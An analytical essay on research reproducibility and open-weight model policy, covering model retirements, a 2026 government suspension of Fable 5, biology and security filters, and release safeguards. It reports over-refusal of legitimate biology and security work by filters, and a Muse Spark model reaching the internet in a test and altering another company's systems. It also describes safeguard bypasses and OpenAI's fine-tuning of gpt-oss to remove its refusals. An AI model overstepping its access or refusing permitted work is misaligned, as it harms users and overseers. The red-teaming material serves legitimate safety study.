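On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex, a language model that wrote code, in three days. (The company has since reused the name for a coding agent.) Researchers had until then to finish their experiments or change models. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an essay from that week, counted 96 computer science preprints that named Codex in their abstracts. This probably undercounts the affected work, because it leaves out papers published elsewhere and those still being written. The essay also refers to "hundreds" of papers that nobody could reproduce any more, which is more than it counted.

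OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, a different model that was worse than Codex at some tasks. After complaints, the company offered to let researchers apply to keep using Codex. It did not explain who counted as a researcher or how long approval would take, and the offer was only for "a limited period of time". An approved team could finish its paper, but the offer would not help readers who wanted to check the work a few years later.

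The essay suggests using open models such as BLOOM instead. That would have protected later studies but could not help those already done with Codex, because OpenAI had never released the weights.

Providers retire models mainly to save money. Dong and colleagues note that the cost of keeping models available grows with the number a company serves. Three days' notice was still unusually short, since software companies normally give months or years. Longer notice helps people finish current work, but they still lose access to the model. By June 2026, about a third of the closed-model papers in Dong and colleagues' audit had used at least one model that was no longer available.

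### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, it received a US government export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

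The directive cited national security without giving details. According to PBS, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials that day that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic replied that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the government shut off a model that had filters and monitoring while anyone could still download a model that could write the same demonstration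 without those controls.

About 100 security experts protested the order in an open letter, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it (The Next Web, *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*).

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after switching it off, though customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

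Nobody seems to have counted the studies that the suspension interrupted. Few probably depended on Fable 5, because the model had been out for only three days. Most users could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or try a competitor's model. People studying Fable 5 itself had no substitute. Those who had started a test before June 12 could not simply resume it in July, because Anthropic had since added a new filter.

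The order should worry researchers outside the United States more than the 19 days suggest. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A provider with better identity checks could have obeyed by cutting off only foreign users, and might then have faced less pressure at home to get the order lifted.

### Claude in US government agencies

Four months earlier, scientists working for the US government had lost access to Claude for a reason unrelated to the model's behavior. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, during a dispute over how the Pentagon could use its models. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) lists some of the places that used Claude, including the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with nearly 10,000 scientists and other researchers, and the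 Department of Health and Human Services.

The health department disabled Claude the following Monday and told staff in an email that day to move their work to other approved products. In NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*, an employee of the department's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* adds that the FDA had originally built Elsa, its tool for speeding up product reviews, on Claude, so the ban might slow the review of new drugs. These reports date from the first days of the ban and do not establish how much work people lost.

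Open weights would have helped these scientists less than the Codex users. Nobody could have switched off a model stored on the department's own computers, but the department could still have forbidden its staff to use it.

### Filters that block legitimate research

A filter can block one subject while leaving the rest of a model usable. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. The company says the model could give a malicious user substantial help with biological weapons, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

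seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to the model around the time of its launch, and the filter blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 9 of 15 on college chemistry. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The test covers only one product at one time, but the pattern is too regular to be chance.

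The retrained filter of August 2026 lets through many more everyday questions about health and education. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. The company has started a programme that gives approved life scientists looser filters.

Other providers block less, but estimates vary widely with the tasks tested. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) adapted 61 routine tasks from published biology. In one, an AI agent had to design 20 peptides (short protein-like chains) that would bind to a cobra toxin, similar to what researchers do when developing an antivenom. Refusal rates on the routine tasks ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and agent software. Most refusals came from the provider's filter.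 With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model itself declined another 4%.

The same benchmark has 46 fictional tasks that hide a real danger in attached data, such as a request to produce a protein that turns out to be toxic. The systems refused between 1% and 62% of these, and nearly all refused the routine work more often than the dangerous work. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters, because the routine tasks were full of alarming words and the dangerous ones were written without them. The result is good evidence that filters react to wording, but it does not show that they stop more scientists than attackers in practice.

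*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) found much less overblocking. Most of the 52 models tested answered more than 98% of 144 harmless biology questions. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily protected models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and their refusals were concentrated on questions close to dangerous topics.

Task length probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Marshall and colleagues asked single questions, while the routine tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* took many steps, and one block can end the whole task. If a filter wrongly blocked 2% of steps at random, a task with 20 steps would fail 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% of the time. A filter that rarely blocks legitimate questions can therefore still stop an AI agent from finishing many legitimate tasks on the same subject.

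Both studies found large differences between models, so a biologist who is blocked by a filter can usually find another model that will answer, though it may be less capable. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on prompts about biological research, leaves open whether cautious filters prevent much harm or mainly get in the way of legitimate work.

Stricter protection can leave harmless work almost unaffected. Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, some weeks after their first test. It refused 73.5% of risky questions, up from 45.5%, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Over the same weeks, refusals of risky questions fell by 15 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20. These swings are another reason a refusal rate measured on a closed model may soon be out of date.

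In security, the best evidence comes from a student competition in which teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 of the teams' requests to language models. Although every request was legitimate, the models refused 12.2% overall, including 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. The models date from 2024, and the study counted vague answers as refusals, so the figures may not describe current products well.

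Explaining the purpose of a request made the models more likely to refuse it. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they were authorised, and 11.6% of the others. Students may have been more likely to explain themselves when a request sounded suspicious, but that cannot account for the whole difference, because the refusal rate fell to 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations from the same requests. The models may have learned to refuse requests containing such claims because attackers make them too.

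When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it restricted AI research as well as biology and cybersecurity, and at first it didn't tell users about the AI research restriction. Goldman quotes critics including Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work in an "under the table fashion." The restriction covered help with building the infrastructure for training large models, so it could have affected people developing open models. Anthropic explained, in remarks Willison quotes, that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. For research, a visible block is still much better, even if it happens more often, because the researcher knows which results to discard.

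Providers do have real misuse to worry about. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted several attempts that year to use its models for research that could help develop biological weapons, and had banned accounts. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* notes that the people involved were researchers and that the work was dual-use, meaning it also had legitimate purposes. A provider could hardly have distinguished them from other biologists by the wording of a single request.

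### Why the cause matters

| Cause | Case | Notice | What researchers could do | Would a downloaded copy have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company retired the model | Codex | Three days | Apply for temporary access or change models | Yes |
| Government restricted the model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | Use another model for 19 days | Yes |
| Government dropped the supplier | Claude at the US health department | None | Move to another approved product | Only if the department allowed it |
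| Provider filtered a subject | Biology on Fable 5 | In place from launch | Use another model or seek approval | Yes, after removing any refusals |

If a provider kept old models running, that would solve the first problem but not the other three. More precise filters would help biologists and security teams but would not stop a provider from retiring a model. The causes can also combine, as when the government suspended Fable 5 because of a possible misuse and the model returned with a stricter filter.

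Downloaded weights help in more of these cases than any single change by a provider would, because the provider no longer controls them. Both virologists and criminals can then use the model without a filter.

### Who pays for the next open model

A stored copy of Olmo 3 will keep working whatever happens to Ai2, but it will not improve. Someone has to pay for the next model, and few organisations without a commercial product can train a good one.

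Ai2 depends on a few funders and on staff whom richer companies want to hire. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia, which makes most of the processors used for AI, announced $152 million over five years for the institute to build open models for science. NSF is providing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, so Nvidia is funding slightly more than half of the largest public grant for fully open models in the United States.

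Ettinger and colleagues estimated a cost of $2.75 million for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, so the whole grant would pay for about 55 such runs. In practice it will pay for far fewer, because it also has to cover salaries, experiments and failed runs. The grant seems large enough to sustain models of Olmo 3's size for several years, but it would pay for far fewer models as large as Kimi K3.

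Staff are harder to replace than processors, since few people outside the big companies have managed a large training run. Lambert, who led work on open models at Ai2, had left by June 2026. After departures like this, it is unclear whether Ai2 will keep training Olmo from scratch. It could save most of the cost by fine-tuning another developer's open-weight model, as it did when it built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1, but the result would not be fully open.

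Ai2's recent releases are partly reassuring. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 said its commitment to accessible research "remains unchanged" and began a week of four releases. The first was Olmicro, whose models Ai2 had trained from scratch. The others were to include AI agents for research and web browsing and a model that handles images as well as text.

However, Olmicro is much weaker evidence about large models. Training its biggest model takes roughly 21,500 processor-hours, while the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.4 million on slower processors. An institute could easily afford the first training run and be unable to repeat the second. The better test will be whether the next large Olmo model is released with its full training data and checkpoints.

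Governments elsewhere have taken a more direct role. Mozilla presents Switzerland's Apertus as an example of owning AI instead of renting it. France provided the supercomputer on which the BigScience collaboration trained BLOOM in 2022. The institute behind K2-Horizon belongs to a government-founded university in Abu Dhabi.

Public money makes a project less dependent on a company's sales, but a government can change its priorities, as the scientists who lost access to Claude found. Researchers who want to compare generations of models also need funding for a series, which a grant for one model does not provide. Anyone can still download BLOOM, for example, but the collaboration that built it was temporary and never trained a successor of the same size.

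### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Most people get open models from Hugging Face, a company. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion* reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had approached Nvidia over the summer because he thought Hugging Face needed more computing power and support to keep growing.

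The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's reported annual revenue of $150 million, so Nvidia must expect to gain from more than the site's current business. Fortune (2026) suggests that open models give customers alternatives to the closed developers and keep more of the market tied to Nvidia's hardware. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a push beyond chips into the software that AI developers rely on. Other companies are also investing in open models. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* mentions the payment company Stripe's $7.5 billion purchase of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models through one service, and Nvidia's own $6 billion agreement with Poolside, which builds open-weight models.

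In its announcement, Nvidia promised to keep Hugging Face open to models from every developer and said that nobody would need its processors to build on the site or run models through it. These promises fit the company's interests for now, since every popular open model creates demand for hardware. Gradual favouritism is a more likely risk than closure. For example, new features might work first or best on Nvidia's processors. The company could also lose interest in hosting files that few people download, since storing them costs money.

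If the main host deleted its files, fully open models would lose more than open-weight ones, because many people keep copies of a popular finished model but hardly anyone keeps its intermediate checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, the final version of the largest Pythia model takes up about 24 gigabytes, while all 154 of its checkpoints take up about 3.7 terabytes. The training data for K2-Horizon takes up 21.6 terabytes. After such a deletion, the finished models would survive in thousands of places, but the material for studying their training might be gone.

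If the deal goes through, Nvidia will own the main download site for Olmo, as well as supplying processors for its training and half of the NSF grant. This reliance on Nvidia is not technically necessary. Google's engineers retrained the smaller Olmo 3 on Google's processors, and anyone may host the files elsewhere. But universities would have to pay for the alternatives.

### What a stored copy protects

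A research group is independent of a company's decisions to the extent that it has its own copies of a model's files and can run them. If it has the weights on its own disks, it can repeat an old experiment even after the developer has closed, changed its filters or received a government order. If it also has the data, code and checkpoints, it can repeat or alter the training, provided it can pay for the processors. A link to a download page or an account with a company that hosts open models does not provide this protection.

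Researchers who have a model's files must still follow their employer's rules and the law. They also need newer models, because old ones lose much of their value for research. Pythia's files are all still available, but the models are now too weak for many studies. Researchers who wanted a similar set of small models with a modern training recipe had to wait until Ai2 found the staff and money to train Olmicro.

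## Release tests, restricted access and law

Nobody can recall a stored copy of a model, so a developer who wants to limit misuse has to act before publishing the weights, or withhold them and give researchers access another way. Developers and governments have tried both. Each arrangement should be judged on how much misuse it prevents and whether another team could still repeat a study on the same model years later.

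### Testing the worst case

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a new model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that determined attackers will modify the model first. They therefore modified the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

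The testers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, relevant data and at least $1 million for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. This training barely affected its general ability.

For biology, they then trained it to browse the web and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures to which another model had added mistakes. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

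The threshold came from OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. No benchmark measures that directly, so Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had judged below High. In biology they also compared it with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

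| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting procedures that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |
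| Four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed every task without hints | Not tested |

OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and OpenAI released the model.

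The conclusion is more convincing for cybersecurity than for biology. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention. In biology, the altered model was close to o3. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent only three months after o3 and was already treating it as High, so the margin was not large.

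The comparison with other open-weight models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because the team did not fine-tune the others in the same way. But the team may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because it used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not retrain the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Skipping that retraining would matter more in a test of a fully open model whose published filter helped attackers find the documents it removed.

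A developer can release a model that passes such a test as openly as it likes, so the test does not make research with the model less reproducible. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is hard to repeat because the company used private training software, described its methods only in general terms and did not release the altered models. Outsiders can still attack gpt-oss with their own methods and publish what they find.

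Small institutes could not easily copy OpenAI's approach. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker whose budget could run to several million dollars, possibly more than the larger Olmo 3 model cost to train. A cheaper test would be to remove the model's refusals, add some specialist fine-tuning and check whether it still performed worse than models that anyone can already download. A fully open developer would also have to test any earlier checkpoint that lacked one of the finished model's safeguards.

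### Why a test result goes out of date

Methods for improving gpt-oss have changed since August 2025, although its weights have not. Many of its failures in cybersecurity came from poor time management and tool use rather than a lack of security knowledge. Better software for running AI agents might fix some of these failures without changing the weights.

An attacker could also use a stronger model as a teacher. Wallace and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from a predecessor of o3, and it did not help. The models of late 2026 are far stronger teachers, and nobody can infer from the 2025 experiment how much they would help.

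However, the same progress gives attackers better models to choose from. An outdated test is therefore a concern mainly when the old model has a lasting advantage, such as running on cheap hardware or having been trained on a subject that later developers filtered out of their data.

Wallace and colleagues share the concern that small increases in risk can add up. Developers should therefore date their results, name the comparison models and repeat the test when attack methods improve. A repeat test can inform the next release, although it cannot undo an earlier one.

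### Staged release

Some developers release a model in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. Today a developer is more likely to offer a model through its own interface first and publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans while it still controls the model.

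Meta's Muse Spark shows the value and limits of offering a model through an interface before publishing its weights. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta made version 1.1 available through its interface on July 9, 2026. On August 5, Meta disclosed that a testing company's mistake had let the model reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and that the model had altered another company's systems. Meta could consider the incident before publishing any weights, but it planned to publish those of version 1.2, to which the lessons from 1.1 might not fully apply.

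Attackers need a model's weights to strip out its safeguards, so a trial period before the weights are released reveals accidents and casual misuse better than it reveals tampering. Releasing small models first has a similar weakness, because some abilities appear only in larger ones.

Staged release does little harm to research beyond delaying it, provided the developer eventually publishes the exact version that people used during the trial. If it publishes only a successor, nobody will be able to repeat studies of the trial version once the developer retires it.

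### Licences and gated downloads

A licence can forbid harmful uses without restricting who gets the files. The licences for BLOOM and Meta's Llama models list prohibited uses. Companies with lawyers generally respect such terms, and a developer can cite them when asking a host to remove an altered copy, but someone planning a crime will ignore the terms. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models were put to Chinese military use although the licence prohibited it.

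Restrictions on use rarely stop anyone from rerunning a study, but they can complicate follow-up work. A licence that bars commercial use may exclude researchers at companies, and one that bars training other models on the output may rule out some experiments. Other developers impose very few conditions. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia, for example, released its 550-billion-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra under OpenMDW-1.1, a licence the Linux Foundation maintains.

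A gated download requires people to identify themselves and accept terms before they get the files. On Hugging Face, the publisher can approve everyone automatically or check each request. The publisher can use the list of recipients to warn them about a fault, but has no control over what they do with the files. A single recipient can defeat the gate by sharing the files publicly, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed.

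The more people receive the files, the more likely a leak becomes. If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with 20 recipients and 63% with 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Restricting access therefore suits material that few people need, such as an unfiltered model trained for comparison or the documents that a filter removed, but it is a poor way to protect a popular finished model.

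Approved researchers can store the files and rerun their work indefinitely, but later applicants may find no one to answer their requests once the project's funding ends. The publisher could avoid this problem by naming an archive to take over the requests or by setting a date on which the files become public.

### Vetted access to closed models

A provider can also keep the weights private and give access only to approved users, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It can then log requests and close accounts, so this approach prevents much more misuse than a gated download. An approved user could still do harm or lose a password, but the provider might notice.

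Vetted access is much less helpful for checking published work. The team that did a study and any team that wants to repeat it need access to the same version of the model with the same filters, and those repeating it may be students or critics with no connection to the provider. A provider could promise access to anyone with a credible plan to repeat a published study, but none of the leading companies seems to have made this a general policy.

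A provider could run vetted researchers' code on its own machines and return the probabilities or internal states they need, beyond the model's ordinary answers, as the National Deep Inference Fabric does for open-weight models. This would deal with hidden filters and missing information without releasing the weights. The provider would have to check that nobody could use the returned data to copy the model, and researchers would still depend on the provider to keep the model running.

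### Legal protection for testers

People who test closed models for dangerous behaviour often have to break the provider's terms, for example by trying to get past a safeguard, and they risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) calls on companies to offer two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts, and an independent body might decide who qualifies.

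More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea, but the law has changed little. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of research from the rules against bypassing digital locks, reasoning that the main obstacles were other things, such as the companies' terms. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws and a shared system for sending them to every affected developer. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt.

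A safe harbour can reduce misuse by getting flaws fixed sooner. Researchers can also repeat someone else's test more safely, but only while the model is available, and the safe harbour does not stop the provider from changing it. Testers of an open-weight model have no account to lose, and most licences let them run whatever tests they like on their own computers.

### Keeping retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it will preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly. This guards against the worst outcome, in which nobody could run a model again. But Anthropic did not promise researchers access to the stored weights, and a company can fail or change hands. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Keeping more retired models available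 in this way would help reproducibility far more than storing their weights alone.

A preserved model that stays on the provider's servers still has its filters and monitoring, so keeping it adds little risk of misuse. The main obstacle is cost, which a provider could reduce by running each old model for a few weeks a year and letting researchers book time in advance.

Publishing the weights of a retired model would go further. xAI did this in August 2025 with Grok 2.5, its best model the year before. A general-purpose model retired for a year or two will usually be weaker than those people can already download, so publishing it would add little risk, though the company should first test it for unusual strengths in dangerous subjects. Releasing GPT-4 this way would help researchers reproduce results from the thousands of papers that used it. Companies may still refuse because the weights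 would reveal how they design their models, or because attackers could look for weaknesses shared with newer ones.

The table summarises the trade-offs.

| Arrangement | Misuse it can prevent | Reproducibility it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case test | Release of a model already known to be dangerous | Full, if the model passes |
| Staged release | Harm from faults that appear during the trial | Full, if the developer publishes the trial version |
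| Licence with use restrictions | Misuse by people who obey licences | Nearly full, though some follow-up work may break the terms |
| Gated download | Casual misuse, until someone leaks the files | Full for recipients, uncertain for latecomers |
| Vetted access | Most anonymous misuse | Limited to approved people, while the version lasts |
| Safe harbour for testers | Misuse of flaws that testers find first | Little, since the model can still change |
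| Preservation by the provider | As much as the provider's other controls | None without access, and good with it |
| Publication after retirement | None once the weights are out | Reruns on the same weights, for as long as copies survive |

### What current rules say

American policy on open weights has been permissive for some time. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the weights for now.

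The main federal document is now the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2. It directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as powerful, using classified tests of cyber capabilities. The order does not mention open weights, and it bars using this part to require a licence for publishing a model.

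The resulting framework, which officials showed to companies on August 4, excludes open models. The government has not published the text, so outsiders know about it only from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with the most advanced capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and does not restrict open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

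Accounts differ on whose models are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for American companies' models, while Axios reports one for open models in general. The difference has little practical effect, because a voluntary American scheme gives Chinese developers no reason to take part.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that exempt models might face review if their capabilities improved sharply. Fortune (2026) found companies that work with open weights unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework, in a letter posted by the policy group Americans for Responsible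 Innovation (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with information about its design and use. Under European Commission guidelines, developers do not qualify if they charge for the model or if the licence allows only research or non-commercial use.

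Even exempt developers need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of their training data. The Act does not require them to publish the data itself, so an open-weight model can qualify for the exemption as easily as a fully open one. Fully open projects should find the summary easy to write.

The exemption from the documentation duties ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For the larger Olmo 3 this gives

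6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴,

or less than an eighth of the threshold. A much larger fully open model could exceed it.

Some of these duties are hard for developers to carry out when other people run the model. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges this and recommends that developers of open-weight models concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

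China may soon regulate model releases as exports. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so studies that used existing Chinese models should remain repeatable. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. Researchers elsewhere have come to rely on Chinese models, and it is unclear how easily Chinese developers could publish new ones under the proposed rules.

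### Bans, reviews and small projects

The American debate intensified in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers. The Commerce Department had earlier considered a listing that would in effect have required American companies to get a licence to use some Chinese models.

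Nvidia and 24 other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Hugging Face, responded with the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition because defenders need capable models too and outsiders can examine open models for flaws. They also point out that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Researchers lost access to one such model, Fable 5, for 19 days. Google and OpenAI signed later, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

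Anthropic also opposes a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals, and calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also doubts the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years.

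Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics of the closed developers, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, worry that closer scrutiny of open models would entrench the largest companies. That worry is a reason to look carefully at how a rule is written, but it does not address Amodei's point about biology.

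Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the campaign against a ban went too far by helping to win an exemption from review. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights is a business decision that should not excuse a company from reducing foreseeable risks. A common reply is that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too. This overlooks how much more a closed provider can do in response. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss suggests a better answer, which is that a reviewer can remove the safeguards first and assess the model without them.

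MacCarthy would also ban models that fail. People usually get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can apply to both. A ban would work best against the largest models, which few people can run at home. It would also heavily burden researchers, who would obey it and might lose the right to repeat their own published work. Any such law should let approved laboratories keep and run the models they have already studied.

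The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has asked lawmakers to protect access to open-weight AI models, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, December 2, 2026).

Non-profit developers worry instead that they won't be able to afford to comply with rules designed for large companies. In 2023 EleutherAI, Hugging Face and four other organisations asked European lawmakers to make requirements for AI models proportionate and workable for open-source projects. Lawyers, audits and paperwork cost a small institute about as much as a large company, but the institute has no product revenue to cover them. Some projects also lack a permanent organisation to take on long-term duties. For example, it is unclear who would report an incident involving BLOOM today.

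Setting the threshold by capability would remove most of this burden. Amodei notes that some industry proposals would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Olmo 3 would presumably qualify. The exemption should depend on what the model can do rather than who made it, because a university's model could be as dangerous as a company's. If a non-profit built a model capable enough to need a full test, a government institute such as AISI could run the test at public expense, so that the non-profit would not be kept from publishing because it couldn't afford one.
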